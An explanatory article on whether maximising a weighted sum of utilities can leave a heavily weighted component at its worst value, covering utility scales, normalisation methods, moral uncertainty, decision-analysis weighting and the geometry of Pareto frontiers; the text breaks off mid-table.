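# Whether maximising a weighted sum of utilities can sacrifice a heavily weighted component

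## Utility functions, weighted sums and what counts as sacrifice

A weighted sum of utilities is a rule for combining several evaluations of the same options into one. Each evaluation is a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. The rule multiplies each number by a positive weight, adds the products and selects the option with the largest total. Economists use such sums to model how a group should choose, and philosophers use them to model how a person should act when unsure which moral theory is true. Even if a weight is read as a measure of how much a component matters, a large weight does not guarantee that the component does well. Maximising the sum can leave a component with nine tenths of the weight at the worst value the situation allows, while a component with one tenth reaches its best.

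### Utility functions

In decision theory a utility function is a numerical record of preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) distinguishes two kinds. An ordinal function records only the order of the options, so any numbers in the right order will do. Such numbers are useless for averaging or adding. For example, one gamble might offer an even chance of two outcomes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and another an even chance of two outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, which favours the first gamble. Replacing the 5 with 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, which favours the second gamble.

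Weighted sums therefore need an interval-valued (or cardinal) utility function, which also records how large the gaps between options are. The usual way to measure these gaps is with lotteries. Suppose a traveller ranks Amsterdam lowest, Bangkok above it and Cardiff highest. She can choose between a guaranteed trip to Bangkok and a lottery that sends her to Cardiff with some probability and to Amsterdam otherwise. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok is at 0.75.

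The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5, Bangkok gets 4, and the new function u' = 4u + 1 describes exactly the same preferences, including those over lotteries. In general, any function a·u + b with a positive represents the same preferences as u. The constant b moves the zero and the factor a changes the unit, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but the ratios of differences stay fixed. On both scales, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff.

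A utility of 0 does not mean that an outcome is worthless, and a utility of 4 for one person is not comparable with a utility of 4 for another. Two travellers may share the same ranking and the same indifference point even though one would love to go to Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives. Adding their utilities requires a further assumption to fix the units, and the meaning of the weights depends on that assumption.

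A resource and the utility it yields are also different quantities. LessWrong's explanatory page *utility function* illustrates this with money. Most people would take a guaranteed $1,000,000 over an even chance of $2,000,010 or nothing, although the gamble is worth five dollars more on average. This choice makes sense if nothing has a utility of 0, the million has 1 and the larger sum has 1.2, because the gamble's expected utility is then only 0.6. The second million adds less utility than the first, so these numbers already include the diminishing returns of money. Utility itself cannot have diminishing returns, because it is the unit for measuring those returns.

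### The weighted sum and its maximum

Let u1 to un be utility functions over the same outcomes and w1 to wn positive weights that sum to 1. The weighted sum is

W = w1·u1 + w2·u2 + ... + wn·un

Each u is a component of the sum. The option set contains all the outcomes, or lotteries over outcomes, that the chooser can bring about. Maximising W means picking an option from that set with the highest value of W. Engineers call reducing several objectives to one "scalarisation", the term Emmerich and Deutz (2025) use in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*.

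Sums of this form arise in three settings. In group choice, the components are the members' utilities. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) starts from a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that leads to such a sum under a unanimity condition. The second setting is the merging of two agents' goals. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, considers two AI systems that create a third, give it a linear combination of their utility functions and hand over their assets to it. In the third setting, a single agent is unsure which moral theory is right. The most popular view that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) discuss in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* is that the agent should weight each theory's evaluation of an act by her degree of belief in the theory and maximise the sum.

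Dividing a cake shows how the maximum depends on the weights. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) imagine a robot that must give a whole cake to Alice, cut it in half for her and Bob to share, or give it all to Bob. Alice and Bob each assign a utility of 0 to no cake, 20 to half and 30 to a whole one. (In the paper they also disagree about the colour of the cake, which doesn't matter here.) The options therefore have utilities (30, 0), (20, 20) and (0, 30), with Alice's listed first.

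Suppose the robot could also give Alice half the cake and throw the rest away. That option, (20, 0), is wasteful, because Bob could have 20 more without Alice getting any less. The Pareto frontier consists of the options without such waste, where one component can be raised only by lowering another. Giving each person half the cake is on the frontier, and so is giving all of it to either person.

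Because the weights are positive, any change that raises one component and lowers none also raises W, so every maximum of W lies on the frontier. The weights determine where on the frontier the maximum lies. Cutting the cake gives W = 20 whatever the weights. Giving it all to Alice gives 30 times her weight, so she gets the whole cake once her weight exceeds two thirds. At a weight of 0.9, giving it all to her yields 27 rather than 20, and Bob gets nothing. Being on the frontier therefore doesn't protect anyone, since an option that leaves Bob with nothing can be as free of waste as an even split.

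### The example of A and B

In the cake example, Alice's weight of 0.9 benefits her, as expected. The next case uses the same weights but has the opposite result.

A chooser divides 100 units of some resource, such as money, between two components. A has weight 0.9, and each unit of resource spent on it adds 1 to its utility. B has weight 0.1, and each unit spent on it adds 10. If x units go to A and the rest to B, then

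u_A = x

u_B = 10·(100 − x)

W = 0.9·x + 0.1·10·(100 − x) = 100 − 0.1·x

A unit spent on A adds 0.9 to the sum, while a unit spent on B adds 1.0. Each unit moved from B to A therefore lowers the sum by 0.1, so W is highest when x is zero.

| Spent on A | Spent on B | u_A | u_B | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 | 91 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 500 | 95 |
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 900 | 99 |
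| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |

Maximising W does take A's heavy weight into account. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, someone who maximises W will give up one unit of A's utility only for at least nine units of B's, because A's weight is nine times B's. With equal weights, one unit of B's would be enough. But the resource can produce ten units of B's utility for every unit of A's given up, slightly more than the nine required. Because this holds for every unit, the maximiser gives all of the resource to B.

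If B gained only 8 per unit of resource, a unit spent on B would add 0.8 to the sum, and A would receive all 100 units. At exactly 9, every division of the resource would give the same sum. A somewhat larger weight would not make A safe in general. Raising A's weight to 0.99 moves the threshold from 9 to 99, which protects A against this B but not against a component that gains 100 per unit.

Every division that spends the full 100 units is on the Pareto frontier, so the last row wastes nothing. A critic can object only that A is at its minimum when it could have had any value up to its maximum.

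Sacrificing a component here means leaving it at or near its lowest feasible value although other options would give it much more. The definition refers to the lowest feasible value, not to 0, because the zero point of a utility function is arbitrary. Adding 500 to every value of u_A would leave A with 500 instead of 0, but A would be no better off, since 500 would now be its lowest feasible value. Ordinary usage is looser. Critch and Russell define a Pareto-optimal policy as one that offers no improvement to one party without "sacrifices" for another, and they count any loss as a sacrifice. By that standard, every step along the Pareto frontier sacrifices someone, including a step that takes A from 100 units to 99.

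### Three senses of representation

People who expect a weight of 0.9 to secure A some representation may have different things in mind.

One is a share of the resource. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) use "Proportionality" for the view that a person with x per cent credence in a moral theory should use x per cent of her resources as that theory recommends. Their example is Jane, who wants to give away her fortune and is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. Under Proportionality, she should split the money. Applied to A and B, with the weights in place of credences, Proportionality gives the second row of the table, 90 units for A and 10 for B. A resource share is easy to check, but it requires something that can be divided. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant concede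 that Proportionality gives no guidance on whether to push a man into the path of a runaway trolley.

On a second reading, sacrifice depends on the outcome, specifically how close the component comes to the best value it could have had. Because the zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, this comparison requires range normalisation, which rescales each component so that its worst feasible value is 0 and its best is 1. In the running example, A's utility rises linearly with spending, so its normalised value equals its share of the resource, and 90 units bring it to 0.9. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a similar measure, the proportion of its attainable expected utility that a theory reaches, but they count from the default point instead of the worst value.

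The default point, which bargaining theorists also call the disagreement point, consists of the utilities each component gets if there is no agreement. On the third reading, a component has representation if it ends up no worse off than it would be by default. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take this as a condition on any candidate agreement in bargaining theory. How strict the condition is depends on the default. If the 100 units are lost without an agreement, the default is (0, 0), and giving everything to B meets the condition because A would have had nothing anyway. If A and B would each keep half of the resource, the default is (50, 500), and the same allocation fails because A gets 0 instead of 50.

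When people bargain, there is often a fact about what would happen if talks broke down. Moral theories bargain only metaphorically, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the default point as something the theorist has to select. One of their candidates is the outcome of doing nothing. Another is the point at which every theory gets its lowest available value. If the theorist selects that point, the third reading excludes no options.

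In each sense, one can ask for a guarantee rather than a good result on one occasion. Guaranteed representation is a lower limit on a component's value that holds for every option set of a stated kind. A single counterexample refutes a claim of guaranteed representation. For example, the last row of the table shows that a weight of 0.9 does not guarantee A any positive fraction of its best value when a chooser divides a resource.

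A case from Kaczmarek and colleagues shows that the three senses can conflict. Ten giraffes are in mineshaft A of a flooding quarry and twenty canaries are in shaft B. Blocking one shaft with bricks saves the animals in it and drowns the others. Spreading the bricks over both shafts kills them all, because the water washes debris into each, and blocking neither lets some of both species survive. The person with the bricks is equally torn between Peter Singer's view that a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's and Shelly Kagan's view that it counts a quarter as much. The paper puts the value of saving the giraffes at 10 on both views, saving the canaries at 20 for Singer and 5 for Kagan, and blocking neither shaft at 16 for Singer and 8 for Kagan. (The paper has 6 giraffes and 12 canaries surviving, which would make the last two values 18 and 9, but neither view's ranking of the options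 would change.) If doing nothing is the default, the options compare as follows, with Singer's view first in each cell.

| Option | Share of the bricks | Fraction of own best value | Compared with the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | none / all | 0.5 / 1 | worse / better |
| Block shaft B | all / none | 1 / 0.5 | better / worse |
| Block neither | none / none | 0.8 / 0.8 | same / same |
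| Block both partially | half / half | 0 / 0 | worse / worse |

Blocking neither shaft gives both views a high fraction of their best value, although neither gets any bricks. On Singer's view, blocking shaft A is worse than doing nothing, even though it achieves half of that view's best value, which seems reasonable for a view with half the credence. Only the last option gives each view its proportional share of the bricks, but it kills every animal in the quarry.

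## What a weight measures

### An exchange rate

With weights of 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, one unit of A is worth nine units of B to the chooser. In general, one unit of component i is worth wi/wj units of component j. Only the ratio matters, so weights of 9 and 1 would lead to the same choices as 0.9 and 0.1.

This rate describes the chooser's preferences. The option set determines how many units of B she can actually get by giving up a unit of A, which is ten in the example of the 100 units. Similarly, someone who values a euro at nine kroner will sell all her euros if the bank pays ten and none if it pays eight. We can't predict how many euros she will keep from her valuation alone, just as we can't tell how much of A there will be from its weight of 0.9.

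Decision analysts, who help people choose between options with several competing objectives, call such a rate a value trade-off. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines it as the gain on one objective that makes up for doing less well on another. "A matters nine times as much as B" isn't yet a trade-off on this definition, because it doesn't specify an amount of A or of B.

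### Changing the units

A utility function keeps its meaning when someone multiplies it by a positive number. Suppose we multiply u_A by 10 and divide its weight by 10:

W = 0.9·u_A + 0.1·u_B = 0.09·(10·u_A) + 0.1·u_B

Every option has the same W as before, so no choice changes. But the weights are now 0.09 and 0.1, which become 0.47 for A and 0.53 for B when rescaled to sum to 1. If we had instead divided u_A by 11 and multiplied its weight by 11, the rescaled weights would have been 0.99 and 0.01. All three pairs of weights lead to the same choices when each is used with its own scale for u_A.

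Any other pair of positive weights would do as well. For every number v between 0 and 1,

W = v·(0.9·u_A/v) + (1 − v)·(0.1·u_B/(1 − v))

so there are units in which A's weight is v. Until something fixes the units, calling A's weight large says nothing about the chooser.

### The range problem in decision analysis

An analyst comparing cars typically scores each car on criteria such as price and fuel economy, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds the results. The scores often run from 0 for the worst car on the shortlist to 10 for the best. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) shows how this can go wrong for a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each, because price matters most to her.

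| | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $16,100 | $16,000 | $15,900 |
| Miles per gallon | 26 | 23 | 22 |
| Performance (0–10) | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Style (0–10) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Sum with 0.7 on price | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Sum with corrected weights | 8.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

(The paper prints the Accord's first sum as 0.3, but its own scores and weights give 3.0.)

With a weight of 0.7 on price, the Cavalier wins easily, although it is only $200 cheaper than the Accord and worse in every other respect. This happens because the scoring spreads those $200 over the full ten points. The buyer presumably had larger differences in mind when she called price important. Monat supposes a range of $8,000. Since $200 is a fortieth of that, the weight of 0.7 should shrink to 0.0175. The other three weights shrink much less, because the cars differ more in those respects. When the weights are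 rescaled to sum to 1, price has a weight of 0.18 and the Accord wins.

The correction follows the rule that the weight on a rescaled attribute should vary in proportion to the attribute's range. Baron (2000) reports in *Measuring value tradeoffs* that Keeney, in a 1992 book, called insensitivity to range "the most common critical mistake".

The usual remedy is swing weighting, in which the analyst asks about the ranges directly. In the version Monat describes, the client first imagines a car with the worst value on the shortlist for every attribute. She says which attribute she would most like to move to its best value, then which she would move next, until she has ranked them all. The top attribute gets 100 points, and she rates the other attributes' moves from worst to best against it. If style came first, the analyst would ask how important a move in performance from 5 to 8 is relative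 to a move in style from 4 to 7. The analyst then divides each attribute's points by the total to get its weight.

For A and B, the imaginary starting point has both components at 0. Raising A to its best value adds 0.9·100 = 90 to the sum, and raising B to its best adds 0.1·1,000 = 100. B therefore ranks first with 100 points and A gets 90, which gives swing weights of 0.53 for B and 0.47 for A.

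### Do people adjust their weights?

Researchers score this adjustment on an index that is 1 when people change their weights as much as the range requires and 0 when they don't change them at all. In a 1995 experiment by Fischer, which Baron describes, respondents weighed starting salaries of $25,000 to $35,000 against vacations of either 10 to 20 days or 5 to 25 days. The second vacation range is twice as wide, so its weight relative to salary should roughly double.

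When respondents assigned weights directly, they hardly reacted to the range. Monat gives an index of 0.12 for this method, 0.62 for swing weights, and 0.63 to 0.78 for a method in which respondents adjusted one range until it mattered as much as the other. Von Nitzsch and Weber, who devised the index in 1993, found values between 0.17 and 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. Even an index of 0.62 would not have corrected the car buyer's choice, because price would have a weight of 0.51 and the Cavalier would still beat the Accord by 5.07 to 4.94.

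A similar insensitivity appears when people put a price on safety. Jones-Lee, Loomes and Philips asked respondents in 1995 what they would pay for car safety devices. On average, respondents offered only 20 per cent more for a risk reduction of 12 in 100,000 than for one of 4 in 100,000. In Baron's simplified example, if the larger reduction is worth $120 and the smaller one $100, each reduction of 1 in 100,000 is worth $10 in the first case and $25 in the second. An analyst can't derive one consistent exchange rate from such answers to use as a weight.

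A 1991 study by Beattie and Baron is easy to misread. Monat lists it among the failures because the weights did not respond to the range in five of its six experiments. But the respondents rated whole options, and the researchers inferred from the ratings how much of one attribute made up for a loss in another. Baron regards stability in that rate as correct. An hour saved should be worth the same amount of money whatever the other options on the list are. The weight on a full swing from worst to best does have to change with the range. Rating whole options does not reliably keep the inferred rate stable, however. A 1994 study by Mellers and Cooke found that the rates did shift with the range, for instance when students rated apartments at different distances from campus.

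Monat proposes keeping the importance weights and taking the ends of the scale from the buyer's experience. If $12,000 would be an excellent price and $20,000 a terrible one, the three cars score between 4.9 and 5.1 on price, so the $200 difference between them hardly matters. He compared this method with swing weighting on 42 students and staff at his institute, using cars of the same kind. The Accord came first for all 42 under his method and for 41 under swing weighting. Six people ranked the Cavalier above the Saturn under swing weighting and nobody did under his method, which he counts in his method's favour. The test supports his method only weakly, because he built it around the case in which shortlist scales do worst. It is also doubtful that the six were mistaken, because the Cavalier was $100 cheaper and the Saturn's only advantages were one mile per gallon and one point of style.

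### Range normalisation

Interviews can fix the units when the components belong to one person who can answer questions about them. For the utilities of different people, or for rival moral theories, philosophers and economists have looked for a formula. The simplest is range normalisation, which in symbols is

û = (u − worst feasible value) / (best feasible value − worst feasible value)

In the running example A ranges from 0 to 100 and B from 0 to 1,000, so û_A = u_A/100 and û_B = u_B/1,000. The original sum becomes

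W = 0.9·100·û_A + 0.1·1,000·û_B = 90·û_A + 100·û_B

Dividing by 190 gives effective weights of 0.47 and 0.53, the same as swing weighting. The "heavy" component had the smaller effective weight once what was at stake for each component was taken into account.

Rewriting the sum like this changes no choice, and B still receives all of the resource. A different step is to keep the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and apply them to the normalised components. If A gets x units, the sum is then

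0.9·x/100 + 0.1·(100 − x)/100 = 0.1 + 0.008·x

which is highest when A gets all 100 units. This repairs the accident of units, since B can no longer win merely because its numbers are bigger. But one component still ends with nothing, and now it is B. Normalisation has replaced one exchange rate with another.

Economists know the method as the zero-one rule. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed it for moral theories, arguing that it treats theories the way democracies treat voters, counting each ballot equally no matter how strongly the voter feels. Others find it arbitrary. Amartya Sen pointed out that setting the worst alternative's utility to 0 and the sum of all the alternatives' utilities to 1 would be just as symmetrical.

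Because the method uses only each component's highest and lowest feasible values, adding a single option can change the units. Suppose the chooser in the running example gains an option that nobody would choose, which destroys something A values and leaves the components at (−900, 0). A's range is now 1,000, the same as B's. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on the normalised components, a unit of resource adds 0.0009 to the sum when spent on A and 0.001 when spent on B, so the whole resource moves from A to B. A falls back to 0, but its normalised value is 0.9 because its worst feasible value is now −900.

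The formula can't be applied to a component without a best or worst value. The standard example is total utilitarianism, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives. Under this theory, adding another happy person always makes the world better, and adding another miserable one always makes it worse. Someone choosing among a finite number of options can still find the range across those options, but there is no range across all conceivable ones.

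### Equal variance

A and B both change linearly as the resource moves between them, so any measure of spread would make B's units ten times too large. The methods give different results when the components' values have differently shaped distributions. Each component below takes values from 0 to 1 over ten options that count equally.

| Values over the ten options | Range | Standard deviation | Best minus mean |
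|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 0, five at 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| One at 0, eight at 0.5, one at 1 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| One at 0, nine at 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.1 |
| Nine at 0, one at 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.9 |

A normalisation method divides each component by the number in its column, so range normalisation leaves all four unchanged. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord object in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that this favours components of the kind in the top row, where almost every decision involves the full range. They imagine Sophie, who has 99 per cent credence in a form of utilitarianism whose values range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 per cent in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad on the absolutist theory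 as the worst possible outcome is on the utilitarian one, so Sophie should tell the truth. Cutting her credence in absolutism to one in a hundred million would not change this, because a range of 20 billion lives times that credence is still about 200 lives.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose equalising the variance instead, by dividing each component by its standard deviation. In the table, the component with five values at each end then has a range of 2, and the one that is mostly 0.5 has a range of about 4.5. The correction grows as extremes become rarer. If only one option in a million were extreme, split between 0 and 1, the second component's standard deviation would be 0.0005 and its normalised range 2,000.

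They want to give every theory "equal say", meaning that equal credence brings equal influence, and they have two arguments that equal variance does so. The first is geometrical. A component's values at n options form a point in n-dimensional space. A component with the same value everywhere has no influence on any choice, so a component's distance from the nearest constant one can measure its say. Ordinary straight-line distance makes this measure proportional to the standard deviation. But if distance means the largest difference at any one option, the same argument leads to range normalisation, and the authors admit that straight-line distance isn't obviously right. The second argument uses the idea of voting power. A tiny increase in credence in a theory should raise the expected value of the decision, as that theory measures it, by the same amount for every theory. Under some assumptions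 about which decisions and rival theories are likely, only equal variance achieves this. Counting just the chance of changing the decision, without the size of the improvement, leads to a different rule, which equalises the average difference between two options. Both arguments depend on a choice of definition to arrive at variance, and the authors call their conclusion tentative.

Equal variance depends on every option in the set, including how many times an option appears. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes two theories that assign the values 18, 16, 6, 0 and 10, 4, 4, 22 to four options. Both have a variance of 54. If the last option is split into two that don't differ in any relevant way, such as flicking a switch to the left or to the right, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, and the second theory loses influence. The book's remedy is to give each option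 a size, or measure, which is divided when the option is split. The variances then stay at 54, but someone has to supply the sizes. Range normalisation doesn't have this problem, since a duplicate never changes the best or worst value.

Irrelevant information can also distort how components are scaled, as the blog post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* explains. Suppose one component depends only on what an agent does on rainy days and another only on what it does on sunny days. If the agent learns to notice, on sunny days, whether a distant star looks redder or bluer than expected, it can plan a separate action for each colour. If the colours are equally likely, the sunny-day component averages over two separate choices, and its variance over all plans halves. Making the variances equal again then multiplies that component by about 1.4, even though the star affects nothing that either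 component measures.

Equal variance can handle some unbounded components if there is a measure over the options and extreme values are rare enough. Suppose a component takes the values 2, 4, 8 and so on. If their measures are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, each value contributes 1 to the mean, so the mean is infinite and there is no variance to equalise. If the measures are 7/8, 7/64, 7/512 and so on, the variance is about 1.6 and the method works.

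### Scaling by the gain from full control

A third method, which *Intertheoretic utility comparison* calls mean-max, divides each component's utility by what the component would gain if the agent pursued nothing else. This gain is the component's best feasible value minus its mean over all the agent's policies, which is what a random policy would give it on average. After the division, the gain is 1 for every component.

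The post argues that this is more meaningful than range normalisation, because an agent's job is to move the outcome from random to best, and it's unclear why the worst outcome should matter. Counting the worst outcome might also invite extortion, since anyone who can threaten something worse can change the units. The option (−900, 0) has much less effect under this normalisation. If it has a measure of 1 in 100 and the divisions of the resource share the rest evenly, A's gain from full control rises from 50 to 59.5 and B's from 500 to 505. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on the rescaled components, A still receives the whole resource.

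Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject the method because of components like those in the last two rows of the table. The two are mirror images, but the one that is nearly always at its best has a gap of 0.1 and the one that is nearly always at its worst has a gap of 0.9, so dividing by the gap makes the first nine times as influential as the second. Duplicating options also changes the mean, and the gap is undefined for a component with no upper limit because it has no best value. A component with no lower limit causes no problem as long as its mean is finite.

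A reader who commented on the post suggested setting the value of one dollar equal across theories, but then found a flaw. If a component's utility is the logarithm of the money spent on it, a further dollar adds more utility when the component receives less. The rule therefore scales down the component's utility as its funding falls. The component then receives even less money, and in the limit it receives nothing. The rule cancels the effect of diminishing returns, which should make a component cheaper to satisfy when it has little.

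### Which options set the units

Each of these formulas is applied to a set of options, either those in the decision at hand, as in Lockhart's proposal, or all those the chooser might ever face. Following Sen, philosophers call the first narrow normalisation and the second broad normalisation. Monat's use of excellent and terrible car prices is a step towards broad normalisation.

Narrow normalisation can lead to cyclical choices. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove this with three theories, here called R, S and T, weighted 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

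| Option | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When only two options are available, narrow normalisation sets the better one at 1 and the worse at 0 for every theory, or does something equivalent. Between X and Y, R and T favour Y, which wins with 0.7 of the weight. Between Y and Z, R and S favour Z, which wins with 0.7. Between Z and X, S and T favour X, which wins with 0.6. The chooser therefore takes Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z, which is a cycle. Narrow normalisation also gives every theory the same stake in every decision, although telling a lie may be trivial for a utilitarian and grave for a Kantian. For both reasons these authors prefer the broad version.

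MacAskill and Ord helped write both works, but *Moral Uncertainty* tentatively favours narrow methods. It argues that if two theories really have no common scale, there is no fact about which has more at stake, so a narrow method can't get that fact wrong. It also argues that a chooser could hardly ever apply a broad method, because she would need to know roughly where her options stand among all conceivable ones.

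## Why the maximum of a sum tends to lie at an extreme

### Sliding a line across the options

With two components, the problem fits in a picture. Plot each option as a point, with u_A measured to the right and u_B upward. The Pareto frontier is then the upper right edge of the option set. Options with the same value of W lie on a straight line, because

w_A·u_A + w_B·u_B = c

describes a line with slope −w_A/w_B. For weights of 0.9 and 0.1 the slope is −9, matching the exchange rate of nine to one. A larger c gives a parallel line further out.

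We can find the maximum by sliding a line outward across the option set without turning it. The last option it touches has the largest W. Raimundo and Von Zuben (2017) picture engineers' weighted-sum method this way in *MONISE*. The weights set only the tilt of the line, and where it last touches also depends on the shape of the frontier.

### Straight frontiers

In the example of the 100 units, the frontier is a straight segment from (100, 0) to (0, 1,000), with a slope of −10. The lines of equal W are slightly flatter, with a slope of −9. The line through (100, 0), where W is 90, meets the vertical axis at 900, so part of the frontier still lies beyond it. If we keep sliding the line outward, it leaves the option set at (0, 1,000), where W is 100. With a weight of 0.92 on A, the slope would be −11.5, steeper than the frontier, and the line would leave at (100, 0). Only a weight of 10/11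 on A makes the line lie along the frontier, so that every division of the resource gives the same W.

This is an instance of the fundamental theorem of linear programming, which concerns linear functions on regions with flat sides. Morrison states in *Linear programming* that a nonempty bounded region always has an optimal solution at one of its corners. If two corners are both optimal, so is every point on the line between them. Morrison adds that any local maximum is a global one, so a chooser who improves the sum step by step never gets stuck at a compromise below the maximum.

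The result is starker with more components. When ten components compete for one resource and each gains at a constant rate, the corners of the option set are the ten allocations that give everything to a single component. Unless there is a tie, the chooser gives the whole resource to the component with the largest product of weight and gain per unit, and the other nine get nothing.

A corner can also lie between the ends of the frontier. Suppose B gains 10 per unit from its first 60 units and only 5 per unit after that. The frontier now has corners at (100, 0), (40, 600) and (0, 800), where W is 90, 96 and 80. A keeps 40 units because B's returns diminish, and it would keep the same 40 at any weight on A between 0.833 and 0.909. Options along the edges between corners can still tie for the maximum, but none is ever the only maximum.

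### Frontiers that bulge outward

A smooth curve has no flat edges. If it bulges outward, the sliding line last touches it where the slope of the curve equals −w_A/w_B, and this point moves smoothly as the weights change. Take the quarter circle u_A² + u_B² = 1, on which the maximum lies at

u_A = w_A/√(w_A² + w_B²)

u_B = w_B/√(w_A² + w_B²)

Equal weights give both components 0.71. Raising A's weight to 0.6 gives A 0.83 and B 0.55, and raising it to 0.9 gives A 0.99 and B 0.11.

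In *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions*, Giovannelli, Raimundo and Vicente (2026) use derivatives to measure how fast the selected option changes with the weights. They minimise their objectives rather than maximise them. If there are no constraints and every objective is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least some fixed amount everywhere, each choice of weights selects exactly one option and the derivatives exist.

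A smooth change can still be a very fast one. Consider a frontier that bulges only slightly:

u_B = (1 − u_A) + 0.1·u_A·(1 − u_A)

The frontier's slope runs from −0.9 where B gets everything to −1.1 where A does. Equal weights select the point (0.5, 0.525), which is nearly an even split. But A gets everything when its weight is above 0.524 and nothing when its weight is below 0.474, so a change of about 0.05 in the weight can move A from nothing to everything.

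An engineer who tries weights on A of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 will find B's end of this frontier four times, A's end four times and the middle once. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, trace such clustering to the link between weights and slopes. Each weight corresponds to a particular slope, and the slope may hardly change over a long stretch of the frontier. To find five evenly spaced points on the shallow curve, the engineer would need weights on A of about 0.474, 0.487, 0.5, 0.512 and 0.524.

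In 1998 Das and Dennis published an alternative called normal boundary intersection. With two objectives, it places evenly spaced points on the straight line between the ends of the frontier and searches outward from each at right angles to the line. In MIT lecture slides, de Weck and Willcox call the resulting spread "remarkably even" but warn that on some inward-bending boundaries the method returns points that aren't Pareto optimal, which the user then has to filter out.

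### Frontiers that bend inward

Suppose there are only three options, with utilities (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1). The middle option is on the Pareto frontier, because moving from it to either end lowers one of the components. If A's weight is w, the three options have sums of

w, 0.4 and 1 − w

The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so no weights select the middle option. In the picture, the straight line between the two ends passes through (0.5, 0.5), and the middle option lies below that line. However we tilt the sliding line, it reaches one of the ends after passing the middle option.

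Flipping a fair coin to choose between the two end options also beats the middle option, since it gives each component an expected utility of 0.5 rather than 0.4. Raimundo and Von Zuben prove that an option can't maximise the sum at any positive weights if a mixture of other options beats it in this way. This is because a mixture's W is an average of the W's of the options in it, so if the mixture has a higher W than the middle option, at least one of the options in it must too.

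In optimisation, a point on the frontier is supported if some choice of weights selects it, and unsupported otherwise. Here (0.4, 0.4) is unsupported. A point at (0.6, 0.6) would be supported, because it would win at any weight on A between 0.4 and 0.6. In Critch and Russell's cake example, cutting the cake in half is supported because (20, 20) lies beyond (15, 15), the midpoint of the line between the ends.

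A chooser who can randomise and cares only about expected utilities loses nothing when maximising the sum excludes unsupported options. Adding lotteries to the option set fills the dent in the frontier, so (0.4, 0.4) is no longer Pareto optimal. But the new frontier is straight. A coin flip between its ends ties with both at equal weights, and at any other weights one of the ends beats it. Maximising W therefore never gives her a reason to flip the coin, even if she thinks it would be fair.

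An engineer who has to build one bridge may not want an even chance of the strongest design or the cheapest, so for her the unsupported designs matter. This is the other limit of weighted sums that Das and Dennis discuss. They explain geometrically why the method reaches all parts of a frontier only if the frontier is convex. (Since they minimise costs, a convex curve in their sense is one that bulges towards the better outcomes.)

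A different formula can reach some of the missing points. Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026) discuss minimising a weighted sum of powers of the shortfalls in *Trade-off Invariance for Weighted Scalarizations in Multi-Objective Optimization*, where a component's shortfall is its distance from its best feasible value. With squares and equal weights, the middle of the three options has the lowest score, 0.36, compared with 0.5 for each end. On a straight frontier, squaring the shortfalls selects a single point between the ends for any positive weights.

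### A single trade-off for almost every weight

In their main theorem, Klemenc and Scagliotti prove that for almost every choice of positive weights, all the options that maximise the ordinary weighted sum W have the same component values. "Almost every" means that weights drawn at random have zero probability of being an exception. The theorem requires no assumption about the shape of the option set. The maximising options may still differ in other ways, such as which of two equally good suppliers the chooser uses.

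A second theorem covers cases in which W has a least upper bound that no option reaches. Again, for almost every choice of weights, the component values converge to the same limits along every sequence of options whose W approaches that bound.

With two components, the exceptions are at most countable, meaning one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. If two different trade-offs tie at some weight, they must differ in u_A, so there is an interval between their two values of u_A. The intervals for different weights can't overlap, because raising A's weight never lowers u_A at the maximum. Each interval contains a fraction, and there are only countably many fractions.

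The theorem shows that the weights do not usually leave several trade-offs tied, so one cannot rely on ties to allow a moderate choice. In the example of the 100 units, a tie occurs only at 10/11, where the weights don't determine which division to choose. Klemenc and Scagliotti consider the simplest straight frontier, on which two costs always add up to 1, and find that the optimum is an end point at every weighting except one half each. They add that overlooking the equal weighting can matter in computation, because the middle of the frontier appears only at that weighting.

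A unique maximum can still be unstable. Compare two weights on A, one just below 10/11 and the other just above it.

| Weight on A | W if A gets everything | W if B gets everything | u_A at the maximum |
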